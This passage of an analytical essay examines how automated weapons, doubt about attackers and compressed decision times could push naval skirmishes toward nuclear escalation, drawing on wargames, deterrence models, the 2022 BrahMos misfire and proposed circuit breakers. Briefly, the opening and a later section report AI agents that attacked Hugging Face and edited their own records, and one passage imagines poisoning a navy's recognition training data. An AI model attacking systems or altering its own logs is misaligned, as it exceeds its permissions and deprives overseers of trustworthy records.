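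AI agents may leave better evidence of their aims than people do. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' written reasoning, whereas few human crews record their reasons at the time. But the transcripts don't show what the agents' operator wanted, and the agents had edited some of their own records. A southern navy that wanted to prove its boat had fired by mistake could hand over the boat's log, but that would reveal the twenty-second rule, and the northern navy would still want to know whether anyone had altered the log.

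## Does uncertainty about the attacker make war more likely or less?

A state that expects to escape blame for an attack has less reason to hold back, but a victim unsure who attacked it may hesitate to retaliate for fear of striking the wrong country. More doubt about the attacker could therefore mean more attacks but fewer wars, or more of both. In 2015 the Council on Foreign Relations warned that unnecessary military conflict would become more likely the longer the United States took to deal with ambiguity in cyberspace. In wargames, though, doubt has mostly made people slower to act.

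### Players who did not know whom to hit

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, a 2025 CSIS report by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, describes three games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Experts from government, industry and universities played cabinet members.

| Suspect | Target | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Players' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid in midwinter | A few, indirectly | Very low | Hesitant and divided |
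| China | Water plant in Chicago | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low | Mostly concerned with Taiwan; looked for a proportionate cyber reply |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Immediate calls for military strikes |

Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. In the Russia game, one private security company blamed Moscow, another blamed activists, and the intelligence agencies had not decided. Some players wanted to wait for proof. Others feared that waiting would invite another attack, and one said they should be willing to "jump the gun".

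The contrast with Iran is weaker evidence than it looks. That game had the clearest culprit, but also by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent, and any of these could explain the calls for air strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and want to run more games that vary one factor at a time. Some of the restraint in the Russia game may also have come from a lack of means, because the players' cyber experts told them that no counterattack on Russian infrastructure was ready and that preparing one would probably take weeks.

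When the organisers asked about the attacker's intent, most players in all three games said it didn't matter. That is discouraging for a government that hopes to avoid retaliation by admitting to an accident. But in these games hackers had clearly broken into the systems on purpose, and the only question was whether they had meant to kill. Players might have treated a real malfunction differently.

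In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a much larger study of doubt about one's own weapons, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. They told some teams that the enemy could cut the team's links to its own nuclear forces, and gave some teams the same ability against the enemy. No team used nuclear weapons out of fear of losing the chance to launch, although many strategists had expected teams with vulnerable links to do so. Many players said the weakness had made them more cautious. In the more serious of two scenarios, 21% of the teams that could cut the enemy's links and had no such weakness themselves used nuclear weapons, while no team without that ability did.

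Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. If the same holds for attribution, a government that is sure of the wrong culprit is more dangerous than one that admits it doesn't know. But the game didn't test this, because every team knew who its enemy was.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether doubt restrains a government depends partly on what it expects to lose by waiting. The numbers in the following example are invented.

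Let p be the chance that the suspect is guilty. Striking a guilty party brings a gain B, perhaps by preventing its next attack, and striking an innocent one costs C. If the government waits and the suspect is guilty, it loses W, for example because a second attack destroys its missiles. Striking now is better on average when

pB − (1 − p)C > −pW

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C + W)

With B = 1 and C = 4, a government that loses nothing by waiting should strike only if it is more than 80% sure that the suspect is responsible. If it would lose 5 by waiting, the threshold falls to 40%. It could then attack a suspect who is probably innocent, on the same evidence that would otherwise make it hold back.

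This version assumes that a government that waits gives up its chance to strike. If it could wait, learn the truth and then strike the guilty party, waiting would be worth p(B − W), and the threshold would become C / (C + W).

| Loss from waiting (W) | Threshold if the chance to strike is lost | Threshold if the government can strike later, knowing the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
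| 5 | 40% | 44% |
| 15 | 20% | 21% |

The prospect of better evidence makes a large difference when a state loses little by waiting but hardly any when it loses a lot, so a good forensic team is most useful in a slow crisis.

Once the threshold drops below 50%, two suspects can both be likely enough to be guilty to exceed it. Suppose a government thinks each of two rivals is 45% likely to be guilty and expects to lose 5 by waiting. On these numbers, it would do best to strike both, although at most one of them did it.

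Between nuclear powers, C would be enormous. With C at 100 and W at 5, the threshold is 94%, so moderate harm from delay barely lowers it. It falls to about 50% only if the government expects waiting to be as disastrous as hitting the wrong country. Leaders would believe roughly that if they thought their own nuclear forces were about to be destroyed. They also have to guess W while under attack, and fear may make them guess too high.

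An automated system won't raise its threshold for firing when waiting becomes less risky unless its engineers have programmed it to. Southern boats set to fire at 40% confidence in wartime would keep that setting in calm periods.

### Hiding behind a worse suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how doubt affects attackers, using one defender and several potential attackers. At most one of them, chosen by chance, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender sees only a noisy signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It can make three mistakes: seeing an attack when there was none, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong party. It gains by punishing a guilty attacker and loses by punishing an innocent one. Its rule for retaliating has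 the same form as the threshold above with W set to zero.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after any attack and suspect other potential attackers less. The others are then less likely to face punishment, so they attack more often too. A country can't deter its rivals one at a time, because each rival's behaviour changes how safe the others feel from punishment.

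Some attackers pose as a more likely suspect. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate an aggressive country whose attacks are usually easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against it.

Real attackers have misled governments even without trying to frame anyone. In 1998 the Pentagon discovered intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues report that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

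In the early 2000s, uncertainty about who was responsible for a cyberattack seems to have discouraged the United States from retaliating. Hackers using Chinese internet addresses stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks, in a campaign later called Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did not retaliate because it was hard to identify the attacker. That is probably only part of the reason, since governments seldom use force over stolen documents even when they know who took them.

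### When better detection backfires

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, better detection often deters attacks. Deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or catches more attacks whose perpetrators it can identify. But they also construct cases in which better detection leads to more attacks.

In one example, the defender is Iran and the potential attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%.

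Iran then installs sensors that catch every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. An apparently Saudi attack no longer proves that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli, and now that Saudi Arabia attacks more often, Iran can't be 75% sure who is behind apparently Israeli attacks either. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

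New evidence can weaken deterrence even when it is perfectly reliable and there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code proves North Korea's guilt, but an apparent attack without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate in those cases. In this example, North Korea goes from attacking at 25% of its opportunities to attacking at 33%.

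Both results depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. In the model, a government that secretly improved its sensors would be no worse off, which gives armed forces another reason for secrecy.

The model also shows why a defender might want to commit in advance to a rule for retaliating. Once an attack has happened, punishing a doubtful suspect can no longer prevent it, so the defender tends to hold back. But some attackers would not have attacked if they had known that the defender would retaliate. An automatic rule would make that threat very credible. The best rule in the model does not call for harder retaliation every time, though, and it may call for less after ambiguous attacks, because deterrence leaves fewer real attacks and so a larger share of alarms are false. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three researchers, warns that hitting back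 hard after every cyberattack could strike the wrong party and escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

The model measures how often attacks happen but leaves out what the punished country does next. The risk of war also depends on the chance that each attack leads to war, which doubt about the attacker may lower. Suppose there would be one attack in a decade with clear attribution, carrying a 10% chance of war, and five attacks with doubt. If each of the five carried a 1% chance of war, the risk over the decade would fall to about 5%. At 3% each, it would rise to about 14%. Nobody has measured these chances for attacks between states, let alone for automated weapons.

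The model also covers only deliberate attacks. The threat of retaliation can't deter a malfunction, although it might make a navy's engineers more careful.

### A war that a third party starts

Catalytic war is a war between two states set off by a third party's action. Cold War strategists worried that a smaller power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange.

James Johnson describes a modern version in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A non-state group posing as someone else attacks a state's nuclear command network, and the state deliberately escalates in response. Johnson expects AI to make such situations more dangerous because events will move faster and cyber weapons and autonomous systems are spreading to more countries. A third party could also target the AI itself, for example by corrupting the data used to train the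 northern navy's recognition program so that northern boats mistake southern ferries for attackers. Real northern boats would then fire the shots, so the wreckage would point to the northern navy.

There are good reasons to doubt that a third party could easily start a war this way. It would have to make two governments believe a false story while each had strong reason to tell the other it was false. Nuclear powers check warnings against several sources, as American officers did in June 1980. A neighbour that provoked a nuclear war might not survive it either, although a terrorist group might not care. Johnson himself calls the debate about AI and deterrence largely theoretical and speculative. In 1998 the teenagers unintentionally misled the Pentagon at a tense moment, and no war followed.

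The trick would probably work best if the third party acted when the two states were already close to fighting, because the victim's threshold would then be lower. Suppose a forged clue raises the victim's suspicion of its rival from 30% to 50%. If the victim loses nothing by waiting and its threshold is 80%, it still won't act. If its threshold is 40%, it will, even without proof that the rival is guilty.

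Automatic retaliation would make a third party's task even easier. One team in the game run by Schneider and colleagues responded to its vulnerable command links by authorizing lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on those links. The team's written plan did not require anyone to establish who had attacked. Doubt had made many teams reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but it led this one to adopt a rule that a third party could exploit.

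### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed in Pakistan. It was the first time one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2022, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistan's air defences detect a fast object over India, which then turns towards Pakistan |
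| 6:50 p.m. | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |
| 10 March | Pakistan's armed forces describe the flight in public, and Pakistan protests to India |
| 11 March | India says a "technical malfunction" during maintenance led to an accidental firing |
| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers |
| March 2024 | The Indian Air Force gives a Delhi court a fuller explanation |

The times come from Pakistan's military spokesman, as reported in The Express Tribune's *India’s ‘errant’ missile and Aman Ki Asha*. Pakistan knew almost at once where the missile had come from, but it had much less evidence of intent, and a radar track can't show whether a missile carries a warhead. According to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), a Pakistani official identified the missile as a BrahMos and described that type as nuclear-capable.

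Pakistan had seven minutes between detecting the missile and the crash, and then waited about two days for India to admit responsibility. The two armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations, but reportedly neither side used it. The source for this claim, *Why India Did Not Use Brahmos Againes Pakistan* (2022), is weak evidence because it is a garbled repost of an unidentified article. Officials may also have spoken privately through other channels.

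The missile was unarmed. *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (Gluck, 2022) reports that it damaged civilian property but killed nobody and hit no military target, and that Pakistan did not appear to threaten retaliation publicly. Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022) and later demanded a joint investigation.

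The threshold predicts this restraint. A lone missile was a poor way to start a war, so the chance that India had fired it deliberately was low. The countries were at peace, so Pakistan lost little by waiting, whereas attacking a nuclear-armed neighbour over an accident could have been ruinous. But the episode can't confirm the theory, because even if India had fired on purpose, Pakistan would have had little reason to strike back over a damaged building.

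CASS, a Pakistani think tank, says there were several indications that Pakistani authorities had considered retaliating, and thinks the situation would have escalated if the missile had caused deaths or destruction. It also warns that the same accident during a crisis could have caused inadvertent escalation. The Indian government later argued in court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. An automated Pakistani system with a rule to retaliate against missile launches could have fired within the seven minutes, before anyone had examined the wreckage.

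India's admission did not end the doubt about intent. The next day, Pakistan's Press Information Department rejected the "simplistic explanation" in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). India then changed its explanation. Its inquiry attributed the launch to human error, Kadidal (2022) reports in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. According to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, the air force said in a court filing that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box while moving it by road. Kazmi, writing for another Pakistani think tank, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely fired deliberately.

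The change has an innocent explanation, because a government that speaks within two days has to do so before its investigation is finished. A suspicious rival may still take the correction as evidence of a lie. The northern and southern navies would face the same problem, and software would probably take longer to investigate than a cable.

### May a state use force against a malfunction?

Suppose a southern boat sinks a northern one because of a software fault. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but leaves open whether that includes an unintended attack. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary, proportionate and immediate enough to count as defence.

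The legal requirement of necessity probably settles most cases. While the faulty boat is still firing, the northern navy can easily justify disabling it, whatever caused the fault. Once the boat has stopped and the southern government has credibly explained what went wrong, there is no attack left to repel, and a strike on a southern naval base would look like punishment, which the law of self-defence doesn't permit. The threshold calculation has no such limit, because B can include the benefits of revenge or a fearsome reputation.

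The difficult case is when the boat has stopped but the northern government doesn't believe the explanation. It might fear further attacks and strike, then learn that there was no threat. On a strict reading of the Charter, that strike would be illegal however careful the government had been. Others would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrow version of this excuse for defensive decisions made on the spot.

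The southern government would need a similar excuse if its boat had sunk the northern one after misclassifying a harmless movement as an attack. Because the error would be the boat's rather than a southern officer's, a lawyer would have to ask whether the navy had built and deployed the boat reasonably. The navy's case would be stronger if it had used good training data, tested the boat realistically, tried to hack it and run trials against an unfamiliar automated opponent.

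States can also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond their control that made it impossible to obey the law. This defence might help if a third party sabotaged a navy's software despite good security. It is weak if two automated patrols escalate because their rules interact, since both navies can foresee that their boats will meet other automated boats.

The law is less clear on the southern boat's warning burst than on a sinking. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook treats warning shots as falling short of a use of force. But a northern boat with a rule for returning fire may not recognise a warning shot the way a person on a ship's bridge can.

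## How could a local exchange become a catastrophe, and how likely is that?

The southern boat's warning burst kills nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use "catastrophic" only for events that cause at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. By most estimates the Second World War killed fewer people than that in six years, so a clash between two navies could reach that scale quickly only with nuclear weapons. The scenario therefore assumes that the northern and southern states both have them.

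Nuclear weapons discourage big wars, but they can make small ones more tempting, because each side expects the other to stop well short of a nuclear exchange. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research centre, argues that AI makes the paradox more dangerous by leaving less time for decisions.

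### From a sunk frigate to a nuclear launch

First, a country has to suffer a loss that its leaders feel bound to answer. A damaged uncrewed boat probably isn't enough. But suppose a southern frigate comes to recover the boat, and a northern missile sinks the frigate with eighty sailors aboard. The southern government is now under pressure to respond, as the players in RAND's wargame were after the first deaths. It could still decide not to. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley and at least 24 died, yet neither nuclear-armed government widened the fighting.

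Next, a strike has to hit something that also serves nuclear forces. To protect its ships from more missile attacks, the southern navy disables the northern radar and communications satellite that guide the missiles. If the northern state also uses that radar and satellite to detect a nuclear attack or send orders to its nuclear forces, its leaders see part of their nuclear command system stop working.

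*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) analyses this kind of mistake using three causes taken from the political scientist Barry Posen: the security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to defend itself makes another state less safe; the confusion of war; and a military doctrine that favours attack. The satellite strike involves all three if the southern navy has trained to blind its enemy early. Targeting software could contribute by ranking the satellite highly for its value in the naval battle, with no data on its nuclear role. Human planners can also miss that role, but they may have more time to ask about it.

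The northern government then has to fear losing its ability to retaliate. It keeps some of its missiles on trucks that move to avoid attack. If its leaders believe southern AI can follow the trucks, the loss of the satellite may look like the start of an attack on the missiles. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three RAND workshops at which nuclear and AI specialists discussed this possibility. Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

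One group of the specialists thought such tracking could succeed, while another, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, expected states to deceive the software. When organisers asked a later workshop how to defeat an enemy's tracking system, participants suggested attacking its sensors and communications, the kind of strike that first frightened the northern government in the naval example.

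American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that leaders who doubt the integrity of their nuclear command might lash out. No team reacted that way in the crisis game run by Schneider and colleagues, but the players were not under real attack, and a rare reaction may not appear among 115 teams.

Last, the northern leaders have to believe that they must decide within minutes. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons can cut this to less than ten, because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. But the deadline comes partly from a government's own launch policy, since a government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for the explosions before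 responding, however fast the missiles are.

The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and Johnson points out that states can skip rungs or climb back down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI-enabled operations below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one by skipping the usual rungs, though no actual case yet supports this.

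### How speed, doubt and secrecy combine

When the satellite goes silent, the northern leaders don't know whether the southern navy attacked it, a third party hacked it, or it failed on its own. They have perhaps fifteen minutes to work this out, whereas OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A person still makes the nuclear decision, but has to guess who did what. Because the northern missiles also seem to be under threat, waiting seems riskier, so the leaders require less certainty before striking.

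Secrecy takes effect much earlier. The satellite's software may have failed in the same way during an exercise two years before, in which case the report is probably classified. The officers on duty have never heard of that failure, and the engineers who could have prevented a second one may not have either. The faults therefore make one another worse. Extra time also helps at several points. If the southern navy had waited a day before answering the sinking, investigators on both sides could have used that time to talk.

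This makes the total risk hard to calculate. Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. If they are, and each has a 10% chance, the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

Suppose instead that one skirmish in ten happens during a severe political crisis, when each step has a 60% chance of happening. In the other nine, each step has a chance of about 4.4%. Averaged over all skirmishes, each step still has a 10% chance. But the chance of all four steps happening is now 0.1 × 0.6⁴ + 0.9 × 0.044⁴, or about 1.3%, which is 130 times the first answer.

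| Assumption | Chance of all four steps |
|---|---|
| 10% for each step, unrelated | 0.01% |
| 60% for each step in one skirmish in ten, about 4.4% in the rest | 1.3% |
| 10% for the first step, then 5% for each later one | 0.00125% |

Faulty software could have the same effect as a political crisis. If one program supplies the navy's map of the battle, the nuclear warning centre and the president's briefing, a single error can mislead all three in the same way. CNAS (2025) counts the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure as one of the factors that determine nuclear risk. In June 1980, American officers could check a faulty computer against separate sensors, so the error went no further.

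The last row of the table shows that a link between steps can also lower the risk. If the first deaths frighten both governments into caution, the later steps become less likely. Multiplying the chances of the steps works if each figure is the chance of a step given everything that has already happened. Nobody has data for such figures, so people tend to use their estimates for calmer times instead.

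### What AI does in nuclear command

Governments have promised more about the launch decision than about the software that leads up to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, the other five nuclear-armed states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that such assurances settle whether every nuclear power will keep AI out of these decisions.

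A US defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. A senior Trump administration official also endorsed human control, according to a news report reposted by Kritik Bakis as *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. But even when a person controls the launch, software can still detect the missiles, summarise the intelligence and rank the options. After a workshop in February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that the US government had no guidance on managing or limiting the future use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

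There is little public evidence of actual systems. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. Such automation goes back to the 1960s and need not involve machine learning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, for example on protecting command networks from cyberattack. The department is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

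The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account. Drawing on contracts and commanders' statements, it describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which try to predict an enemy's launch or disable the weapons before it happens. Contracts are better evidence of what a government wants than of what works. Even so, these operations matter because promising human control over American missiles does nothing to reassure a rival that fears American software is searching for its missiles.

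The best-known Russian system, the Soviet-era Perimeter, predates modern AI. By most accounts, it was built to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says that Russia still has it in service, as far as its author knows. Russia has also revealed plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone, originally called Status-6. Geist and Lohn note that it would need some autonomy because it is hard to communicate with anything deep underwater.

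AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A secret project might not appear in published requests, but the study is still better evidence than most. The Kritik Bakis repost, however, cites AI experts and strategists who say that Russia and China already use AI in their command-and-control systems. This claim is hard to assess because "command and control" can mean anything from sorting messages to transmitting a launch order.

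*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers a wider category that includes "nuclear-related" weapon systems. It finds that AI is speeding up decisions and improving warning and targeting, but also adding vulnerabilities that could raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The naval example falls almost entirely within this wider category, since nobody in it has given AI any role in the launch decision.

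### The sceptics' case

AI Frontiers gives several reasons why no government is likely to let a machine start a nuclear war. Leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Armed forces also have little to gain, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance, unlike the thousands of moving targets that AI helped to find in the 2026 war with Iran.

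Horowitz adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and their leaders want to keep their options open, so both have reason to distrust an algorithm trained on simulated attacks. The difficulty of a disarming strike strengthens his main argument, that governments with secure retaliatory forces have less reason to gamble on AI. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once, send each location to a weapon, and hit the launcher before it moved. Tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors, better batteries and better software. War plans already allow for rapid defeat in conventional fighting, so speed alone wouldn't surprise nuclear planners. Faster recognition of a launch might even give leaders more time to think.

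Another, simpler objection is that nobody has demonstrated the whole mechanism. Known incidents show separate parts of it, but none went from an automated skirmish to a nuclear crisis. Even if each of the four steps is plausible, the full sequence can still be very unlikely.

Part of this case rebuts a claim that careful critics don't make. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that present systems could contribute to nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information, amplifying their blind spots and speeding up escalation. AI Frontiers largely agrees. It rejects the idea that a machine will launch the missiles, but holds that AI is making people more likely to launch them, through arms races, misperception and shorter warning times.

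The argument from secure forces is weakest for states that lack them. Horowitz himself suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. He also thinks autocrats who distrust their officers may come to prefer machines, whereas AI Frontiers expects autocrats to be the least willing to hand over a decision. Both could be right, because a dictator who would never let a machine decide whether to launch might still use one to make sure his officers obey. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, so a government might automate to strengthen its threats even if it doubted the software.

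Secure missiles also don't fully solve the problem of shared command systems. Horowitz acknowledges that where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, even a purely conventional war could endanger the nuclear forces. A state with plenty of surviving submarines can still be unsure whether its orders will reach them.

The lack of a complete demonstration should lower confidence in the scenario but can't rule it out, because a complete demonstration would be a nuclear crisis. Horowitz says there is no empirical evidence to decide between the two sides, and suggests each may be right at a different time. The danger is greatest when armed forces first adopt a system and trust it more than it deserves. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore useful warnings. Their confidence comes to match its performance only later. A nuclear force has few real attacks to learn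 from, so that last stage could take a very long time to reach.

### Published probabilities

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler made the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of inadvertent nuclear war. They studied the chance that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch, but their study didn't involve AI. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it, and combined public information about past alarms with assumptions about how leaders would react. Their estimates ranged from a small fraction of 1% to several per cent a year.

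A much cruder version shows why the range is so wide. The four higher-level American threat assessments in the eighteen months to June 1980 work out at about 2.7 a year. If each has a chance p of leading to a launch, and they occur at random, the chance of at least one launch in a year is

1 − e^(−2.7p)

This is about 2.7% a year if p is one in 100, and about 0.003% if p is one in 100,000. Almost all of the difference between high and low estimates comes from the choice of p. The alarm rate comes from records, but p has to be a judgement because no false alarm has ever led to a launch.

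The probability of a machine-speed war is even harder to estimate. No such war has happened, and nobody knows how often rival automated systems have encountered each other, so even the alarm rate is unknown. Many near misses may be secret, and software updates can change the risk from one month to the next. Adapting the 2013 estimate would not help much, because it concerns false alarms between two countries and leaves out the fighting that leads to the nuclear decision in the naval example.

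Precise figures circulate anyway. AI Frontiers repeats the 95% figure for nuclear use in Payne's 21 wargames, whose rules rewarded harsh moves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI in nuclear decisions, but the setting expresses the Bulletin's concern and is not a measurement. Any yearly percentage for a flash war is also a judgement, and anyone who offers one should be able to say how many encounters it assumes, what chance it gives each step, and whether one crisis could raise all these numbers.

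## What could slow an exchange, expose near misses and establish who acted?

Armed forces can make a flash war less likely without knowing how likely it is. A navy can adopt some safeguards right away by changing its own software, but others require a treaty with a rival it distrusts.

### A circuit breaker for both sides

In their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an arms treaty that would define an "escalation metric" combining measurements such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, a circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon and decision-support system would pause offensive action or scale it back. Surveillance would keep running so commanders could find out what was happening.

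A war has no equivalent of the exchange that paused trading in 2010, so each side would have to install a circuit breaker in its own weapons and trust the other to do the same. The paper cites the body that polices the chemical weapons ban as a precedent. That body's inspectors can count drums of chemicals, but software is harder to verify because a navy could replace it hours after an inspection. A side that secretly disabled its breaker would gain an advantage, because its weapons could keep firing after the enemy's had stopped.

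Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an aggressor might also get what it wanted while staying below the threshold. They would design the metric to catch subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. But they accept that defenders might still lose some ground.

The paper's suggested measurements would also miss the fastest exchanges. In the jamming incident, the power grew 237-fold in a minute with no new combatant, front or type of weapon. A breaker for the two patrols would have to track something that changes within seconds, such as the number of automatic replies in the past minute. The idea is still only a proposal, and the paper recommends that the Pentagon test designs in simulations first.

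### Limits that one side can adopt alone

A navy can cap the number of automatic replies its boats make. Suppose the southern boats may reply five times before they must wait for an officer. At a round gain of 1.2, a 10-watt burst grows to about 25 watts in five rounds, compared with 2,400 watts after thirty. The navy can also make each reply weaker. With a southern k of 0.5, the exchange dies out against any rival whose k is below 2, so southern engineers don't need to know the exact northern value. A rival that discovered the cap could use up the five replies and then jam freely until the officer answered. This advantage would be small with jammers but much larger with missiles.

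Geographic limits keep the two sides' systems from detecting each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), suggest that states agree on areas off limits to autonomous systems. A navy could also set such a limit alone, for example by allowing automatic fire only near its own ports. Limits are politically difficult where both states claim the water, because staying away looks like giving up the claim. A rival could also broadcast false navigation signals to lure a boat out of its permitted area.

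The simplest limit is to hold fire when only uncrewed systems are at risk. Leaders sometimes do this already. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the southern navy had written that judgement into its boats' rules, there would have been no warning burst. But a rival could then destroy or steal the boats at little risk. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. After an incident like that, a government still has time to think before it protests or retaliates.

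Horowitz and Scharre suggest a middle course, a "shoot-second posture", in which a state announces that its autonomous craft will return fire but never fire first. If every state follows this rule, nobody fires. Under it, the two patrols would have kept their radars locked on each other until somebody ashore intervened. The rule fails if a boat mistakes some other explosion for an incoming shot, because the boat then fires first while following its instructions. The rule also gives an attacker the first shot, a risk that a navy can accept more easily with an uncrewed boat than with a frigate.

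### Near-miss reports without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting reports of such mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which it still runs.

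A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. An analyst may phone with questions, then removes names and other identifying details. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the person's name and returns it as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the event another way, it can still find that the person broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. The scheme doesn't protect anyone who reports a crime or an accident.

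NASA circulates warnings and publishes the anonymous reports. The reports are very useful for finding causes, but they can't show how often something happens because nobody knows how many people don't report. A military version of the system would therefore do more to spread engineering knowledge than to improve estimates of the risk of war.

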